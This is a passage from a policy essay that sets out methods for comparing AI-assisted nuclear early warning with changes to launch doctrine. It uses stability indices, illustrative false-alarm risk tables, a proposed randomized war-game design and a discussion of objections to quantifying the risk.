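In an invented example, two equal rivals would each lose 80 per cent of what they value by striking first and destroy 90 per cent of what the other values. Striking first costs 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.83, and striking second costs 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.96. The ratio is about 0.86 for each side, and the index is 0.75. If one side then uses AI to find the other's mobile launchers, and so would lose only 50 per cent by striking first, its ratio falls to 0.55. The other side's ratio falls to 0.79 because striking second has become worse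 for it. The index drops to 0.44 because of a danger that would not show up in a test of the tracking software's accuracy.

The index can't measure the main benefits that advocates claim for AI in warning. Kent considered only the structure and posture of nuclear forces, and left out stress, ambiguous information and mistaken beliefs about an enemy's intentions, which he thought nobody could quantify. Software that halved false alarms would therefore leave the index at 0.75, as would a better radar, a hotline or more rehearsal by the president. Giving up launch on warning would not change it either, because the calculation already assumes the side that strikes second absorbs the attack before it retaliates.

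Kent also used the index only to compare forces and did not think it measured the absolute stability of a relationship. Within that limit, it was good for testing popular beliefs. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), which used an earlier version of the method, found that cutting both arsenals could make a first strike more tempting if the remaining weapons were easier to destroy. Kent's memoir adds that sending more submarines to sea in a crisis improves the index. A rival might see that move as preparation for an attack, and the index leaves out such reactions.

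Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that analysts usually give force posture too much weight. Davis collected plausible stories of how a leader might come to strike first, and most depended on desperation or fatalism, such as a conviction that total war was already inevitable. Such a leader might not care whether the index was 0.75 or 0.44. The index is still worth calculating for any AI that finds or hides weapons, but it should be only one of several measures.

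### The annual risk of a mistaken launch

A shorter version of the earlier false-alarm model can compare AI with a change of doctrine. Multiply the number of false alarms that reach a leader each year by the chance that the leader launches in response to one. These figures are invented, and they average calm periods with crises:

| Option | False alarms a year | Chance of launch on each | Annual risk of a mistaken launch |
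|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |
| AI in early warning | 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.00075 |
| Changed launch doctrine | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.15% | 0.000075 |

Because leaders trust the remaining alarms more, AI cuts the risk by only a quarter. The doctrine cuts it by 90 per cent.

The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.00065 lower with the doctrine than with AI, so the doctrine is better unless it raises the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by more than that, which is about one extra attack in 1,500 years. This assumes that AI does not affect the risk of deliberate attack and that a deliberate attack would do about as much harm as a mistaken launch. If it would do twice as much harm, the threshold would be half as high.

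This threshold depends on how common false alarms are. If one reached a leader only once every 50 years, the difference would shrink to 0.00013, and a much smaller loss of deterrence would reverse the result. A government with an excellent warning system therefore has less to gain from changing its doctrine.

Suppose the software in this example removed 90 per cent of the false alarms instead of half, and leaders still launched on 1.5 per cent of the rest. The risk would be 0.00015, still higher than under the doctrine. Further tests of the software's accuracy therefore could not settle the comparison, and evaluators would learn more by studying how leaders respond to alarms and how rivals would respond to the doctrine.

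Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that countries agree to keep the total risk of an accidental launch below a ceiling such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They take the idea from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Such a limit leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it, so it would apply equally to AI and to older systems.

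A ceiling is fairer to the alternatives than a promise to keep a human in the loop, because it applies to the result. But it does not identify the best option, since two systems could both meet it even if one were ten times safer, and every option in the table is at least 750 times above it. Saltini and Pan also propose a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. The AI in the table meets that goal but is still a worse choice than the doctrine if the doctrine adds little risk of deliberate attack.

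### Defining the need before the options

One model is the analysis of alternatives that the Pentagon normally carries out before it commits to a major weapon. Analysts start with a military need, list different ways to meet it, and compare the effectiveness, risks and lifetime cost of each. For the largest programmes, an office that does not run the project sets the terms of the study.

How officials define the requirement can decide the result. If they ask for a system that merges data from 300 sensors within five seconds, AI will win, because hardly anything else can do it. But if the requirement is to give the president ten minutes with confirmed information, AI has to compete with earlier detection, a shorter briefing and a doctrine that removes the deadline. The comparison should judge every option by how well it serves the purpose officials care about.

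Options matched by purpose should also have similar budgets and equally modern equipment. If one option costs far less than the others, analysts can add other measures to it until the total costs are roughly equal.

Pentagon planners have long used a checklist to assess whether a change in doctrine, organisation, training or policy could meet a need without new equipment. Applying it to nuclear command is difficult because an office that buys software has no authority over when a president would launch. The White House would probably have to commission the study, or at least authorise the analysts to consider launch doctrine.

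People who build or sell any of the options should not evaluate them. The National Academies describe a Pentagon agency that both supports combat forces and tests their systems, which makes it an "aider" and a "grader". A similar arrangement for nuclear AI would give evaluators a reason to go easy on their own product.

Not every use of AI needs such a study. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists signs that a use is relatively safe, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, clear criteria for judging it and a way to isolate the software if it fails. Forecasting when a pump will need replacing easily meets these conditions, but advising on whether an attack is real does not and should get the full comparison.

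### A controlled exercise

Sensor records can show how often software raises false alarms, but only people can show how leaders react to them. Evaluators could study this by assigning teams at random to one of six conditions:

| Tools | Launch on warning allowed | Ride-out |
|---|---|---|
| Present tools | 1 | 4 |
| Improved tools without AI | 2 | 5 |
| Improved tools with AI | 3 | 6 |

The teams with improved tools but no AI might have a clearer display, data from an extra sensor and a human analyst. Comparing conditions 2 and 3 shows what AI adds to modern equipment. Comparing 1 and 4 shows the effect of doctrine alone, and condition 6 shows how much AI still helps once the doctrine has changed. Under ride-out, players would need to know what forces and communications would survive. Otherwise, they might launch because they did not believe they could wait.

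Each team would face several incidents, including false alarms, real attacks and cases with ambiguous evidence. The AI should be wrong about as often as it is in engineering tests, and the extra sensor and the human analyst should make realistic mistakes too. If half the warnings in the exercise signal real attacks, players will reasonably believe them more than a president should, because attacks are so rare that most warnings outside the exercise would be false. Adding many quiet periods and harmless incidents would reduce this problem. If evaluators test people who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as the Federation of American Scientists proposed, they should do so for every option being compared.

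Adversary teams should play in separate rooms and include specialists on the country they represent. They would see only what a real rival could see, such as a public announcement of new software, new antennas or submarines leaving port. Before and after each change, they would estimate the chance of an American first strike and decide whether to raise their own alert. Specialists on China may judge differently from Chinese leaders, but this would at least show whether a measure that reassures its owner alarms informed people on the other side. Another group should try to deceive the AI, the extra sensor and the human analyst, with equal time and money for each.

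Researchers have run nuclear games as experiments. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a partly controlled war game with 580 players to study cyberattacks on nuclear command. Contrary to a common worry, they found that uncertainty and fear about cyber weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to strike first. *Evidence of the unthinkable* introduced SIGNAL, an experimental war game testing whether nuclear weapons designed for limited use make players quicker to cross the nuclear threshold, and compared its results with a survey experiment. Using both formats is a good precaution because a result that appears in only one may be caused by the format.

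The number of players is a serious constraint because few teams use nuclear weapons. In one scenario of the cyber game, none of 115 groups did, and in another, 9 of 97 did. If about 10 per cent of teams launch in the present system, evaluators would need roughly 430 teams in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 5 per cent. Few governments could find that many qualified people. Alerts were much more common, with 33 per cent of groups going on alert in one scenario and 81 per cent in the other. About 80 teams per condition would be enough to detect a fall in alerts from 80 to 60 per cent. Evaluators could also record how much of the available time each team used and whether it checked the raw sensor data.

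Language models can help choose the scenarios. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate conflicts between the United States and China under different nuclear postures, randomly varying assumptions such as allied unity, appetite for risk and the conventional balance. Running thousands of variations takes few resources and may reveal conditions in which a new doctrine or tool performs unexpectedly badly. The results would still be a model's guesses about people, and a model used to evaluate AI advice might make the same mistakes as the model that gave it, so human teams should replay the most important cases.

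Before anyone plays, the evaluators should write down their main measures and how they will weigh them. They might decide how many extra missed attacks they would accept for each false alarm avoided. Otherwise an office that wants AI could emphasise speed if the software turned out fast but unreliable, and opponents could emphasise its worst mistake. The evaluators should also specify when to repeat the study. Developers may replace a model several times before engineers finish a radar, so the results for the AI teams will go out of date first.

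### Objections to measuring

Direct counting is not a practical way to measure the risk of an event that has never happened. If one false alarm reaches a leader every ten years, evaluators would need about 200 years of records to be reasonably sure that a new system had halved the rate. Confirming Saltini and Pan's ceiling by counting would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

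Saltini and Pan address this by breaking the event into steps that evaluators can study separately. An event tree starts with a fault, such as AI reporting a threat that doesn't exist, and follows it through each safeguard. Suppose this happens once a year. An automatic check misses 1 per cent of such faults, officers miss 1 per cent of those that remain, and a leader acts on 1 per cent of what gets past them. If these failures are independent, the annual risk is 1 in a million. But if the officers see the same faulty data as the automatic check, they might miss half of what it missed. The annual risk would then be 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the failures are connected.

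Exercises supply the human part of the tree, but critics reasonably doubt that players behave like presidents. An article in War on the Rocks about a cyber deterrence game responds that, to some extent, "the alternative to wargaming data is no data at all". That is slightly overstated for nuclear command, where evaluators also have histories of false alarms, sensor records and interviews with former officials. Comparing teams also requires less realism than forecasting what a president would do. Even if players launch twice as often as a president would, evaluators can learn which tools make launching less likely, as long as the exaggeration is similar in every condition. The exaggeration may differ, however, because players who know the AI is part of a test could be more suspicious of it than officers who have used it for years.

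Secrecy limits who can take part and what governments can publish. An evaluator can't reveal which missiles a satellite tends to miss. But much of the method is less sensitive than the results. The National Academies recommended sharing Strategic Command's tool for assessing the risk that deterrence will fail more widely within the government, and thought outside experts could review the tool's general scope and method. SI 526-01 is a partial precedent, since the released copy includes the definitions and the radio link's grades but not the numbers of tests.

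A government could run the exercise first with fictional countries and plausible, unclassified performance figures, and publish everything. Officials with security clearances could then repeat it with real data and report only whether the ranking changed. This would not fully satisfy sceptics at home, and a rival government would have little reason to believe the second result.

The last objection is that a precise figure will make people feel safer than they should. Hayes raises this about the grades for the airborne radio link, and the danger is greatest when a busy official sees a single number without the assumptions behind it. Davis accepts that nobody can validate models of a leader's decision to strike first, but values them for making the reasoning explicit enough for others to challenge. Saltini and Pan add that trying to quantify the risk would be worthwhile even if governments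 found they couldn't, because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. Both replies are persuasive only if evaluators publish ranges and say which assumption, if changed, would reverse their conclusion.

### What evaluators could still rank

A comparison often does not need exact figures. Suppose the AI in the earlier example raises the chance of a launch on each remaining alarm to between 1 and 3 per cent, depending on how much leaders come to trust it. The annual risk is then between 0.0005 and 0.0015, so AI could be better or worse than the present system. If practising with the AI's failures keeps the chance between 1 and 1.5 per cent, the annual risk is at most 0.00075, which is lower than the present system's even though the true figure is unknown.

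Whether AI with practice is better than the new doctrine depends on how much the doctrine weakens deterrence. If the doctrine adds less than 0.0004 a year to the risk of deliberate attack, it is better across the AI's whole range. If it adds more than 0.00065, AI with practice is better. Between those figures, the better option depends on how leaders respond to the software. Experts who can't agree on the exact loss of deterrence might still agree that it is below the lower figure or above the higher one.

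A fair comparison would still leave some pairs of options unranked. One option might clearly reduce false alarms while another made a rival less afraid, and no experiment can determine how much of one benefit is worth giving up for the other. Evaluators should then report both results so that elected leaders can choose with knowledge of the tradeoff.
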